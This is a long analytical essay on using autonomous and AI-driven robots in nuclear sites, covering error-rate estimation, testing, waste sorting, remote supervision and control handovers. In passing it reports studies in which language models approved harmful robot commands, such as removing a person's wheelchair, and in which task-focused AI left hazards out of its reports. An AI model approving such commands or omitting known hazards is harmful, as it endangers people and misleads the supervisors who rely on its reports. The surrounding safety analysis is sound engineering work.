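A list of principles can cover more than a list of situations. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes ETHAN, a system that ranks plans only in exceptional circumstances and assumes engineers have already checked the robot's normal behaviour. A separate planner generates the plans and labels each with the principles it would affect, and ETHAN picks the least bad one. Its designers didn't have to foresee the particular emergency, but they relied on the planner to detect that a plan might, for example, endanger someone.

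When no other rule applies, a default rule can make the robot ask for instructions or, if it can't reach anyone, withdraw, provided the way out is safe. The white paper recommends a fallback for each task in case it fails. It also recommends that a robot check whether its internal map still matches its surroundings, and alert someone if it can't correct the map. Engineers can use model checking to confirm that the default operates whenever no other rule applies. Bremner and colleagues found a case their rules didn't cover when their checker supplied inconsistent comparisons between tasks. No task came out best, so the robot chose nothing. They assumed that such comparisons would not occur, but a default could also have covered them.

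The reply works only if the robot can tell that the case is new. The smart home had a rule that covered fires, so it applied that rule instead of asking for help, and the result was wrong. A waste-store robot might likewise mistake a reacting drum for a warm light fitting and carry on with its survey. Engineers can have the robot withdraw whenever a reading is uncertain, but it will then abandon more surveys.

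At point 31, the default would bring the robot back so that a person could choose the next step. A site can probably accept that a few times a year. If it happened on most rounds, people would still make most of the decisions, but later and with a half-finished survey.

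## Is the robot's judgement more reliable than a worker's?

A robot that turns back at point 31 leaves the decision to a person, which helps only if the person is likely to choose better than the robot. Workers misread instruments, get tired and take shortcuts. Burroughes and colleagues, who are developing the robotic glovebox with AI, want to automate glovebox work partly because human operators are inconsistent. Engineers can estimate error rates for people and for machines, but it is hard to find estimates of both for the same task.

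### What to compare with what

A worker in a waste store has a written procedure and a supervisor, while a robot would have a guard and a remote supervisor. A fair comparison includes these controls and uses the same task for both.

If a worker sorting waste puts 1 item in 100 in the wrong container and a supervisor catches half of these mistakes, 1 item in 200 ends up in the wrong place. A robot that gets 1 item in 50 wrong makes twice as many mistakes as the worker, but if a radiation detector catches nine in ten of them, only 1 item in 500 ends up in the wrong place.

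The robot's arrangement now looks better, but only because it includes a detector, so the comparison doesn't show that the robot's judgement is more reliable. If the site gave the worker the same detector, and the detector and the supervisor caught mistakes independently, the worker's arrangement would misplace 1 item in 2,000.

The comparison also has to include what happens after a mistake. Adelard warns that if recovering from an AI failure is far more dangerous than the task the AI took over, the site may need more confidence in the AI than anyone can provide. A robot that spares a worker ten minutes beside a drum, but sometimes needs two people to drag it out of the aisle, may not reduce the risk. ONR expects the assessment to cover the system's whole life and to compare AI with the alternatives, but accepts that there is often little real-world data for the comparison.

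### Estimating human error

Nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of human error for decades, because a reactor's safety depends partly on its operators. One of their methods is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Boring and Blackman explain that an analyst starts with a standard error rate and multiplies it by factors that describe the working conditions.

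The standard error rate is 1 in 1,000 for an action and 1 in 100 for what the method calls diagnosis. According to *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), the figure for actions comes from simple ones such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Diagnosis covers all the thinking involved, from working out what is happening in the plant to just deciding to act. Most tasks involve both diagnosis and action, so the analyst normally adds the two rates. Choosing between the heat and the survey is almost entirely diagnosis.

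Eight factors can raise or lower these rates: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty, and how the organisation works. The time factor compares the time people have with the time they need, so five minutes may be ample for one decision and too little for another. A little stress can improve performance, but excessive heat, noise, poor ventilation or radiation can make it worse. A worker in an air-fed suit beside an unexpectedly hot drum might have several of these problems at once.

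The table applies SPAR-H's multipliers to that worker's decision. "High stress" doubles the error rate, a "moderately complex" task doubles it again, and an incomplete procedure multiplies it by 20.

| What the analyst counts against the worker | Calculation | Estimated chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 1% |
| High stress and moderate complexity | 0.01 × 2 × 2 | 4% |
| An incomplete procedure | 0.01 × 20 | 20% |
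| All three | see below | 45% |

When three or more factors raise the estimate, the analyst uses a formula that keeps it below 100%. If N is the standard rate and F is the product of the multipliers, the estimate is N × F ÷ (N × (F − 1) + 1). Here N is 0.01 and F is 80, which gives 0.8 ÷ 1.79, or about 45%.

The worker and the drum are the same in every row, but the estimate varies by a factor of 45. Some rows would be easier to defend than others, because Whaley and colleagues warn analysts against counting one influence twice. If the worker is under stress only because the procedure doesn't mention heat, the analyst should count only one of those factors. They also tell analysts to leave a factor at its normal value when they know too little to judge it. An estimate of 1% may therefore mean either that conditions were good or that the analyst didn't know what they were.

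The figure for incomplete procedures is the most relevant here, because a worker who needs judgement almost by definition has an incomplete procedure. The 1% figure applies to a worker with adequate instructions. By SPAR-H's multipliers, people at point 31 could be wrong quite often, so a robot could match them with a higher error rate than the standard figure suggests.

SPAR-H's estimates are also uncertain because the method was designed for risk models of nuclear power plants, where trained crews follow detailed procedures in a control room. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) compared the predictions of several such methods with the performance of real crews on a reactor simulator. Different methods, and different analysts using the same method, can produce noticeably different results. In 2012 the US regulator began developing an improved method, partly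 because the existing ones were based on too little data. For routine work, a site's own records of mistakes would probably be a better guide than any of these methods.

### Failure bands for safety equipment

The international standard IEC 61508 sorts electronic safety equipment into four bands, called safety integrity levels, by how rarely it fails. It uses one scale for equipment that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency cut-off, and another for equipment in frequent or continuous use.

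| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure in each hour of frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

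SPAR-H's standard rate for diagnosis falls on the boundary between levels 1 and 2, and its rate for simple actions on the boundary between levels 2 and 3. The levels apply to a defined safety function, such as cutting the power when a whisker touches something, and engineers can say exactly when that function has failed. A level 2 rating therefore doesn't show that a robot would decide better than a person. The standard also requires a disciplined development process, so a low failure rate in tests is not enough to earn a level.

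A choice between the heat and the survey has no such definition. Adelard points out that if anyone could specify the right output for every input, engineers could probably build the system without AI. So the pond robot's whiskers could have a safety integrity level, but the software that decides which part of the pond to survey first probably could not.

### How many tests would be enough?

Without a complete specification, engineers have to rely heavily on testing. If a robot chooses badly with probability p in each trial, its chance of making no bad choices in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need enough trials that a robot with p equal to 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

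Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes 29,956. If the robot fails once during the tests, the 1-in-1,000 claim requires about 4,740 trials.

Running this many trials is manageable for software that classifies stored photographs, but much harder for a robot that has to drive to each decision. The robot at JET made two rounds a day, so if each round had included one trial of its judgement, 2,995 trials would have taken about four years and 29,956 about 41 years. Choices that the instructions don't settle come up less often than once a round. If they came up in only one round in 50, even 2,995 trials would take more than 200 years.

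Engineers could stage the surprises by putting heaters behind drums in a mock-up, or run thousands of trials in a simulation. But the robot needs judgement most in situations that nobody anticipated, which engineers can't stage. Adelard adds that even detailed simulations simplify the real world, and that engineers have little idea how small differences between the two affect a learned component.

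Somebody also has to decide whether the robot chose correctly in each trial. Adelard expects that a person will have to do this in most applications, because the AI is doing work that normally requires human intelligence. Assessors may disagree, and if experienced workers gave different answers in 5% of cases, no number of trials could show that the robot was wrong in fewer than 0.1% of them. The site could count only choices that every assessor considered dangerous, which would support a narrower but more useful claim.

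Less evidence from testing might be needed if the robot could recognise its own doubtful decisions and refer them to a person. Many learned components produce a confidence score with each answer. Adelard found little evidence that these scores match the probability that the answer is right, and advises against relying on them in operation. A robot that withdrew whenever its score was low might still drive past a reacting drum if it gave a wrong answer a high score.

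### A new aisle can undo the claim

A test result applies to the conditions of the test. For a learned component, those conditions include how often each kind of input occurs. Adelard explains that such a component tends to perform better on inputs that were common in its training data, so its overall error rate can change when the mix of inputs changes.

If the waste-store robot misreads 1 in 2,000 clean drums and 1 in 20 rusty ones, it will misread just under 1 in 1,000 drums overall in an aisle where 1% are rusty. If the site moves it to an aisle where 20% are rusty, it will misread about 1 in 96. The error rate rises only because more of the drums are rusty, since the robot, its software and the kinds of drum are the same in both aisles.

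Sensors that slowly lose sensitivity can have a similar effect. So can software updates, because retraining a component to correct one mistake may introduce others that seem unrelated. According to Adelard, even changing the order of the training data can significantly alter the result. A site that retrained the robot to recognise rusty drums would probably have to repeat all 2,995 trials, including the ones with clean drums.

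ONR accepts that some changes do not need a complete retest and suggests working out what each change could affect. It would still require a new assessment when a site puts an AI system to a different use, although lessons from the first use might speed this up. Replacing a lamp in the waste store might need only a small check, but moving the robot to another building would need a much larger one.

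An advocate could object that this is a double standard. No site makes a new worker take 2,995 tests before entering a waste store, or repeat them after moving to another building. Workers qualify through training and far fewer assessments, and they still make mistakes afterwards.

Supervisors have long experience of how people go wrong, and far less of how learned components do. Copies of the same software also share the same faults, and Adelard warns that one systematic fault could make every copy fail together. If that software mistakes a reacting drum for a light fitting, twenty robots running it will all drive past the drum, whereas twenty workers will have different blind spots and one of them may have seen a reacting drum before.

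Uniformity has advantages too. Software doesn't lose concentration at the end of a shift, and when a robot makes a bad choice, engineers can reproduce it by replaying the recorded inputs, which is rarely possible with a person's mistake. Holding robots to a stricter standard than workers is reasonable where many copies would share one fault, but harder to justify for a single robot whose worst mistake is a wasted trip.

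### Two ways to sort waste wrongly

Waste sorting offers a better comparison of people and machines than point 31 does, because the decisions are frequent and someone can usually check afterwards whether they were right. Nuclear sites separate low-level waste from intermediate-level waste, which is more radioactive and costs more to store and dispose of.

Suppose a site has 10,000 items and 2% of them, or 200, are intermediate-level. A sorter that misses 1% of these puts two of them in the low-level container. If it also mistakes 5% of the other 9,800 items for intermediate-level, it sends 490 low-level items down the more expensive route.

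This sorter is wrong about 492 items, or nearly 5% of the total. A sorter that labelled everything low-level would be more accurate overall, with only 200 errors, or 2%, but it would miss every item that mattered. A claim that a machine sorts more accurately than people therefore means little without both error rates.

Engineers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing how suspicious the software is.

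| Setting | Intermediate-level items missed | Low-level items sent to the expensive route |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: misses 1%, false alarms on 5% | 2 | 490 |
| Relaxed: misses 5%, false alarms on 1% | 10 | 98 |

The cautious setting avoids misplacing eight intermediate-level items but sends 392 low-level items down the expensive route unnecessarily. It is therefore worth using if misplacing one intermediate-level item is more than 49 times as bad as overpaying for one low-level item. ONR wants dutyholders to consider this balance when they write the system's requirements. The software cannot work out how much worse a misplaced item is, just as the waste-store robot could not work out the value of finding a fault.

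#### The people are ahead for now

One use of AI in ONR's second sandbox was sorting waste. At present, people identify particular items by eye and then check them with a gamma detector. This process has produced no misconsignments (waste sent down the wrong route). The AI would identify the items instead, and the detector would still check them. The developers want to sort faster without losing accuracy.

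So far the AI's detection performance is about 80%. If that means it finds four in five of its target items, it would miss 40 of the 200 in the example above. The detector can correct a false alarm, but it cannot correct a miss if the item never reaches it. The site could also scan everything the AI left behind, but it would lose some of the speed it hoped to gain.

The comparison currently favours the workers, although their perfect record needs the same scrutiny as a robot's. They would have to sort 2,995 items without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that people misplace fewer than 1 in 1,000. The robot may improve, and a site might accept slightly slower or less complete sorting if using the robot kept workers away from the waste.

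Repeated observations can compensate for an unreliable component. In another sandbox application, an AI estimates how runny a sludge is, with a preliminary target of being right about at least two drops in every set of three. If it were right about each drop 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would meet that target in 97% of sets. But the errors may not be independent, since the same lighting or an unfamiliar sludge could spoil all three estimates. The waste-store robot would have the same problem if it took three thermal readings of a shiny drum from one position.

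#### Auto-SAS

Nuclear Restoration Services' Auto-SAS project aims to automate the whole job of sorting waste. According to ONR, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority told an industry seminar in March 2026 that autonomous sorting could make waste classification more accurate, keep people away from harm and save more than £400 million in storage and disposal. The savings estimate assumes that developers finish the technology and that sites apply it to a wide range of mixed waste.

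Because the manual process has had no misconsignments, the claim about accuracy makes more sense if the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. A machine that correctly identified more low-level items could save a lot of money even if it found no intermediate-level items that people had missed. When testing begins in 2027, the project could settle the question by having the machine and experienced sorters assess the same waste, then publishing the rates of false alarms and missed intermediate-level items for each.

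### An imaginary AI in a real glovebox

Burroughes and colleagues studied a glovebox in which a robot would find a radioactive sample, then cut, clean and package it. The modified glovebox and its two robot arms existed and were built for low-activity samples, but the AI was hypothetical. The team based it on image-recognition software they already used for research. Using a hypothetical AI let the engineers work through a safety case without the risk of operating the finished system.

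The engineers followed a method called SACE, which researchers at the University of York developed for autonomous systems. They listed the points at which the robot would have to make a decision and its options at each. They then compared the true situation with how the robot might represent it, and looked for combinations that could lead to harm.

For example, the arm might move an object into its own mounting frame because it had wrongly identified the path as clear. The collision could damage the frame and break the glovebox's containment, so the team required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame. The robot might also grasp a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached and spread contamination inside the box.

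The team found too many possible situations to analyse, even in a glovebox, a small, closed space where the operator controls the lighting, pressure and humidity. It narrowed its work to four tasks: moving to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample, and classifying objects. SACE gave no procedure for confirming that the team had considered every relevant condition, so the team relied on colleagues to review its list. The project was about 40% complete when the team described it.

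Burroughes and colleagues did not measure how often the robot or a human operator would make a mistake. They did find that fixed automation could easily replace the robot's autonomous decisions in a significant number of cases. They also warn that adding AI could make an otherwise sound system less safe and estimate that it roughly doubles the time engineers spend on safety assurance, at least at first.

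A site could therefore find that AI outperforms the worker and still have a poor reason to use it. If the arm always needs a particular tool for a particular cut, a fixed check that the tool is attached would be easier to verify than either the AI's choice or the worker's memory. Comparing human and robot judgement matters for the decisions that remain once engineers have automated the rest.

### Trucks and talking robots

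Mines have used large self-driving machines for much longer. Driverless haul trucks have carried iron ore in Western Australia since 2008. In August 2014, one collided with a water cart driven by a person. The state's mine safety regulator reported that the cart had turned into the truck's path, and that the truck reacted but could not avoid the collision.

An incident count might record this collision as a failure of the truck or of the driver. In a fair comparison, it counts as a failure of the arrangement that put both on the same road, including how each learned where the other was going. The comparison should also use collisions per distance travelled on similar roads, since a mine that replaces most of its drivers will naturally have more collisions involving driverless trucks.

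Even an excellent record for the mine's trucks would be limited evidence of how reliable a robot's judgement would be in the waste store. A central system assigns the trucks their routes, and they drive on roads that the mine has mapped and mostly keeps clear. Their record can show that machines drive reliably under those conditions, but it contains few choices like the one between the heat and the survey, because the mine has arranged the work so that the trucks seldom face them.

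Robots that use language models come closer to making such choices. Because a language model is trained on large amounts of text, it may recognise a danger that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, if its training text covered chemical reactions in waste drums, it might infer that unexplained heat deserves attention.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, introduced in 2025, tests whether a model can recognise dangerous situations, with some of its questions drawn from hospital injury records. Later that year, researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University reported that language models had approved harmful commands for a robot, including commands to take away a person's wheelchair or other mobility aid. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to how often current models fail.

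They remain useful as examples of what to test. Most people would refuse to take away somebody's wheelchair even without a written rule, but a site cannot assume that a robot shares the common sense its procedures leave unstated. Questions about household injuries also cover only part of what a robot needs in a waste store. It might correctly answer that a hot drum is dangerous but fail to recognise one in front of it.

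### Letting the robot practise beside a worker

A site can collect better evidence without giving the robot control by having it record what it would do while a worker makes the decision, then comparing the two later. ONR suggests a similar use of trials and early operation, for example to measure both kinds of error in autonomous sorting, provided that strict controls keep any failure safe.

If the robot and the worker agreed on 960 of 1,000 items, reviewers could start with the 40 disagreements. They would learn which mistakes only the robot made and which only the worker made, which is more useful than an overall accuracy figure for each. A site might find that the robot was better at spotting small items late in a shift but worse with anything partly hidden.

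Adelard suggests this arrangement could be used permanently, with the AI alerting an operator when its judgement differs from theirs. This might reduce mistakes in complex or monotonous work, as long as the operator makes the final decision and does not come to rely on the alerts. The robot could then improve the results even if it were less reliable than the worker, because it only has to detect some of the mistakes the worker misses.

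Reviewers would also need to check a sample of the 960 items on which the robot and the worker agreed. A thick metal casing could make an intermediate-level item look like ordinary scrap to both the camera and the worker, and neither would raise an alert.

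## Can a person supervise from a distance?

A remote supervisor has to catch a mistake while the robot is making it, using only camera pictures and sensor readings, whereas reviewers can return to a wrongly sorted item the following week. Even people who would let the waste-store robot choose for itself usually want it to be able to call someone.

If the radio does work at point 31, the robot can report the heat to a control room. How much the person there can help depends on the job the site has given them.

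### Approving, vetoing and answering calls

When a supervisor must approve each action, the robot proposes one, such as a detour to the heat, and waits for an answer. To answer well, the supervisor needs to know almost as much as they would to propose the detour themselves, including what the drums contain and whether anyone is working nearby. The robot can wait indefinitely, but a reaction in a drum might limit the time available to decide. If the robot needs permission before each of its 40 survey points and each answer takes 30 seconds, the supervisor spends 20 minutes a round on approvals.

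With a veto, the robot announces what it will do and does it unless the supervisor objects. The supervisor must already be following events, because there is no time to catch up. A robot moving at half a metre per second reaches a drum three metres away in six seconds. If the video arrives a second late and the stop command takes another second, the supervisor has four seconds to notice a problem, decide and press the button. One team in DARPA's underground contest worked with a ten-second delay, which would make this veto useless.

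A supervisor on call does other work until the robot or an alarm signals that the robot needs help. They then have as long as the robot can safely wait to find out where it is, what it has done and why it stopped.

| Supervisor's job | What they must know | How quickly they must act |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Enough about the options to choose between them | Before the hazard gets worse, since the robot waits |
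| Watch, with a veto | What the robot is doing now and what it will do next | Within the veto period, less any delay on the link |
| Answer calls | Nothing at first, then everything relevant to the problem | Before the robot can no longer wait safely |

Adelard describes three similar levels of oversight. For nuclear uses, it considers the most realistic level to be one where a person mediates all decisions, or at least the key ones, but warns that this may not suit systems that have to decide quickly. A site can also mix the three. It could require approval for any movement close to a drum, allow a person to veto detours elsewhere, and leave routine driving to the robot unless it calls for help. None of these levels works while the radio is down, when the robot can only do what its designers arranged for that case.

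### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the on-call job is harder than it looks. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must then handle the rare and confusing cases without the routine work that used to provide practice for them.

Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially timing and the sense of how hard to push a control. An expert operator who has spent months only watching may perform like a beginner. If the equipment responds oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether it is faulty or they have misjudged the control. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use.

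Operators also need to know what has been happening recently. Bainbridge notes that people who ran industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once has much less information.

Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens, so a supervisor can't rely on watching all the time. An automatic alarm has to monitor the process, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. She calls the resulting job "very boring but very responsible". Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

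A supervisor might get little practice at intervening. In the 35-day trial at JET, the robot averaged 140 hours between significant interventions. If six supervisors had shared these equally, each would have handled one.

Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial process control, and her argument applies most strongly to systems that nobody can simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight. She accepts that people can intervene by hand if the process can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. She thinks an automatic response is essential for failures that develop within seconds. A survey robot standing in an empty aisle can usually wait, so its supervisor has a better chance of intervening in time than a pilot does. The supervisor of a robot holding a drum in mid-air may have much less time.

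### Lapses of attention and too much trust

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied people supervising several machines at once. Twelve participants, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated military drones on missions against air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events and the other with 13.

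The participants used four versions of the software, with three people on each. One version showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third added recommendations for avoiding busy periods. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the participant was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the participant had not noticed that they needed attention. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only when the participant was doing nothing else, so this category excludes problems that people missed because they were handling another drone.

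Participants who received recommendations had particular trouble in the busy sessions, where they spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they neglected drones in difficulty. A robot that suggests a better survey route every few minutes could distract its supervisor in the same way.

Three people per version is too few to rank the versions with confidence. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the times it measured would not apply to a waste store. The study is better evidence that a person can have time to act and still miss the problem, in which case a 30-second veto period gives no protection because the supervisor doesn't notice it has started.

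More recently, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) tested how people with different levels of experience supervised a simulated tracked ground robot as it explored difficult terrain. Participants could intervene once per mission, by giving the robot a new point to drive to. Everyone watched the same recorded run until they intervened, so any difference in timing came from the person and not the robot. The researchers then compared the time of each intervention with the time of a failure they had built into the run. A nuclear site could test its own supervisors this way, with recordings of its robots getting into trouble.

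Attention also depends on trust. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), a review of earlier research, distinguishes complacency (a general expectation that the technology will work) from automation bias (relying on it without checking). It also describes the "lumberjack" effect, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes people significantly worse at noticing and responding to failures.

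Experience can reasonably lead a supervisor to trust a robot too much. If 199 of a robot's 200 proposals are sound, a supervisor who approves all of them without reading is right 99.5% of the time and works faster than a careful colleague. The site will discover that the supervisor isn't reading the proposals only when the bad one arrives.

The opposite problem arises when the robot calls too often. In the earlier example, 47 of 50 heat readings were harmless. A supervisor who has answered dozens of false alarms may dismiss a real one. ONR wants dutyholders to guard against both errors, because too little trust also reduces the benefits of automation.

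*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that an AI model given a specific task can leave out hazards it would otherwise have reported. A robot told to look for leaks might omit dangerous heat from its report, and a supervisor who trusted the report would have no reason to check for it. The paper also summarises research showing that people pay less attention to information from automated sources.

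### How many robots can one person supervise?

Engineers often estimate this with a formula called fan-out, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) traces to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003:

robots per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore it. If each robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, one person can supervise 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 robots, because the supervisor has time to help the other five in turn while the first works alone. If each robot needs 5 minutes of help, one person can supervise only 10 ÷ 5 + 1 = 3.

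Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise vary widely with the task. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) put the figure at 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier findings that one operator can command between eight and twelve robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites a study in which the benefit of adding simulated search robots tailed off at about eight, but its own experiments suggest that some tasks have no such plateau.

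*FleetScape* (2026) used the same idea to choose the size of a drone fleet for an inspection study. In pilot tests, replanning a route took about 51 seconds and taking manual control about 38. Each drone needed attention every 263 seconds on average, and about half of those occasions were take-offs after charging, which took the operator only about 5 seconds. These figures imply a limit of 9 to 12 drones. The limit would be lower if the drones needed attention just as often but for longer tasks than take-offs, so a fleet sized for quiet, repetitive work may be too large for a mission with many unexpected problems.

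#### Why simultaneous alarms break the formula

The formula assumes that the robots need help one at a time. With six robots that each need 2 minutes of help in every 12, the supervisor is busy for all 12 minutes, so any delay makes a robot wait. Cummings and Mitchell cite evidence that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Four robots would keep this supervisor busy 67% of the time and five would take 83%, so the practical limit is nearer four.

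In practice, calls for help can overlap. If four robots call at random and each needs help a sixth of the time, there is about a 42% chance that when one calls, at least one other already needs help. With six robots, the chance is about 60%. Queues raise both figures, because a robot still needs help while it waits.

The calls may also have the same cause. If a power cut stops the wireless routers and all six robots need help when the link returns, the last will wait 10 minutes even if the supervisor starts immediately and takes no breaks. Several robots might also detect a fire or a leak together and call at once, so the queue could be longest when a quick answer mattered most.

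*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots practising object handling would take up, on average, between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. This figure is extrapolated from a single robot, and the paper notes that an average does not limit the number of simultaneous alerts or how long robots wait for help. It suggests staggering the robots' work and pausing only those that need help.

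Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula's interaction time, counting both the time a robot spends in a queue and the time it has a problem nobody has noticed. If that delay averages 3 minutes in the first example, the predicted maximum falls from 6 to 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 3. In their experiment, including the delays reduced the predicted maximum by between 36% and 67%. The reduction was smallest for the version that acted automatically unless a person vetoed the action, which left people the least to do.

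They present the result as an upper limit and do not claim to predict exactly how many machines someone can handle. Even so, the original formula can give absurd answers for a reliable robot. With JET's 140 hours between significant interventions and an hour to deal with each, it gives 141 robots. Nobody could keep track of that many, and a single network fault could leave most of them waiting for days.

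Pausing some of the robots during a busy period may help the supervisor. *From One to Many* (2024), a study of people working with robot swarms, found that tasks seemed harder when more robots were active, particularly over longer periods. A site could let a supervisor pause four robots while dealing with two others, as long as the four can wait safely where they are.

### Five days in Karlsruhe

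The formula also fails at the other extreme, where one robot needs all of a person's attention. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day emergency exercise in Karlsruhe run by KHG, the organisation that provides robots for nuclear accidents in Germany. The researchers took part as trainee operators. KHG's robots had no autonomous capabilities, so a person controlled every movement from a truck parked at a distance.

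After a warm-up in a warehouse, the trainees had to drive a tracked robot with an arm to a mock-up of a contaminated room. They opened the door by hooking a wire loop over the handle and reversing the whole robot while controlling the arm. Inside, they had to find an object the size of an AA battery, lift the lid from a shielded container, put the object in, close the lid, then drive the robot out and shut the door. A second person drove a small camera robot to give the operator an outside view, as KHG does on every such mission, so one robot's work required two operators.

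Three operators attempted the mission, which took about 65 minutes on average. Two of them needed a safety spotter near the robot to guide them as they backed it out. In a real accident, the room might be too radioactive for a spotter, and the robot might not get out. As the operators tired, they made more and more unnecessary movements.

Chiou and colleagues conclude that the operator's mental workload was the main limit on performance. Some of that workload came from narrow camera views, poor light and delayed images, and the rest came from controlling the robot and its many-jointed arm by hand. Better cameras would help with the viewing problems but would not reduce the work of manual control.

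They therefore recommend variable autonomy. The robot could drive itself through a safe area while the operator studied the pictures, or help steer in a narrow passage. The operator could take full control for a delicate movement or an unforeseen failure. KHG's professional operators said they wanted this kind of gradual introduction.

The exercise is good evidence that full remote control is exhausting, at least for trainees, but weaker evidence that variable autonomy would help. Nobody repeated the mission with it, and the researchers who recommend it also develop it. Experienced operators might also have managed without the spotter. The team kept notes and talked informally with KHG's staff because formal measurements would have interfered with the exercise.

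In the waste store, variable autonomy would suit a robot that normally drives itself but needs help to look behind a drum. The supervisor would get regular practice and a reason to follow what the robot was doing, but the site would have to make sure that control passed safely between supervisor and robot every time.

### Handing over control

In 2010, at the Arkansas Nuclear One power station in the United States, a switch from automatic to manual control of the control rods was not properly completed, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) use this incident in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* to argue that the handover itself can be a major hazard. They think a plant should share control between people and AI only if it can show that the risk during handovers is acceptable.

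One paper examines how each step of a handover, in either direction, could go wrong. The person might miss the warning sign, accept control before they understand the situation, or start to take over and not finish. The machine might ask for help too late, or stop checking for faults before the person has taken over. A person might also hand control back while something is still wrong.

Handovers from person to machine can fail in a similar way. If an operator becomes ill while moving a drum, the robot may need to take control before the drum hits something. RAICo is developing software that can keep a gripper closed against the operator's command, and each time it does this, it briefly takes control from the operator.

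Mascherona and colleagues recommend a structured procedure, with backups if it fails. For the waste-store robot, a site could require the following:

- The robot stops in a stable position and shows the supervisor its location, its last action and the reason for the call.
- The supervisor confirms that they have taken control, and the robot acknowledges it.
- The screen shows who is in control at all times.
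- The robot stays still until the supervisor confirms the handback.

Stopping first gives the supervisor time, which a reactor operator may not have. It also causes delay, so it would be a poor rule for a robot that is blocking an escape route.

The analysis identifies ways a handover could fail but does not estimate how often these failures happen. Its claim that handovers are highly risky rests partly on a misplaced citation to an article about whether large language models could take over from humanity. The Arkansas incident is better evidence, but it is a single case from a reactor. Researchers still need to count failed handovers with real robots, including minor failures that a supervisor corrects within seconds.

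Some decisions must be made too quickly for a robot to hand them to a remote supervisor. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* reports research suggesting that automation may handle a failure better when time is critical, and that a person should take over in most other cases. The robot should therefore brake for a falling drum on its own, but it can ask a person whether to investigate the heat.

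### What the supervisor needs to be told

When the robot calls from point 31, the supervisor may not know what has happened in the last hour. They need more detail than "unexpected heat" but less than the full sensor record. They need to know what the robot measured, how it interprets the reading, what it plans to do and what will happen if nobody answers.

The explainable rover that Luckcuck and colleagues propose would tell the inspector why it can't go somewhere and also explain its past actions. In their example, it detects an obstacle on the way to point B and drives to point C instead. If the operator asks why, it explains that its sensors showed an obstacle and that it has instructions to avoid collisions. It could also show a picture so that the operator can check whether the obstacle is actually a shadow.

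This works because the design sends a copy of all the robot's information to one central component. That component chooses the plan and records the readings, the robot's interpretation of them and the event that triggered the choice. If a separate part of the robot could act without sending its information there, nobody could reliably explain what that part had done. The researchers had not yet built the design when they described it in 2022.

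The robot's explanation would be shorter in an emergency, because giving every detail at once could delay the supervisor's decision. At point 31, it might give the temperature and whether it is rising, a thermal image, the distance to the nearest drum and the time left before the robot has to turn back. The supervisor could ask for the rest later.

Designers don't yet know exactly what supervisors find most useful. In a 2022 study of explanations in nuclear facilities, some of the same researchers gave 16 people scenarios, asked what they would want to know, and compared the answers with how people explain things to one another. Luckcuck and colleagues also cite two user studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the robot's goal, though in one study this may have been because those explanations were longer and more detailed. Sites should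 probably test explanations with their own supervisors, under time pressure, before choosing a format.

A clear explanation can also be wrong, for example if the robot mistook a reflection for heat. Adelard says current AI technologies cannot meaningfully explain a particular output, although simpler methods such as decision trees are easier to follow. The rover's rules can explain why it went towards the heat, but not why its image classifier mistook a drum for a light fitting.

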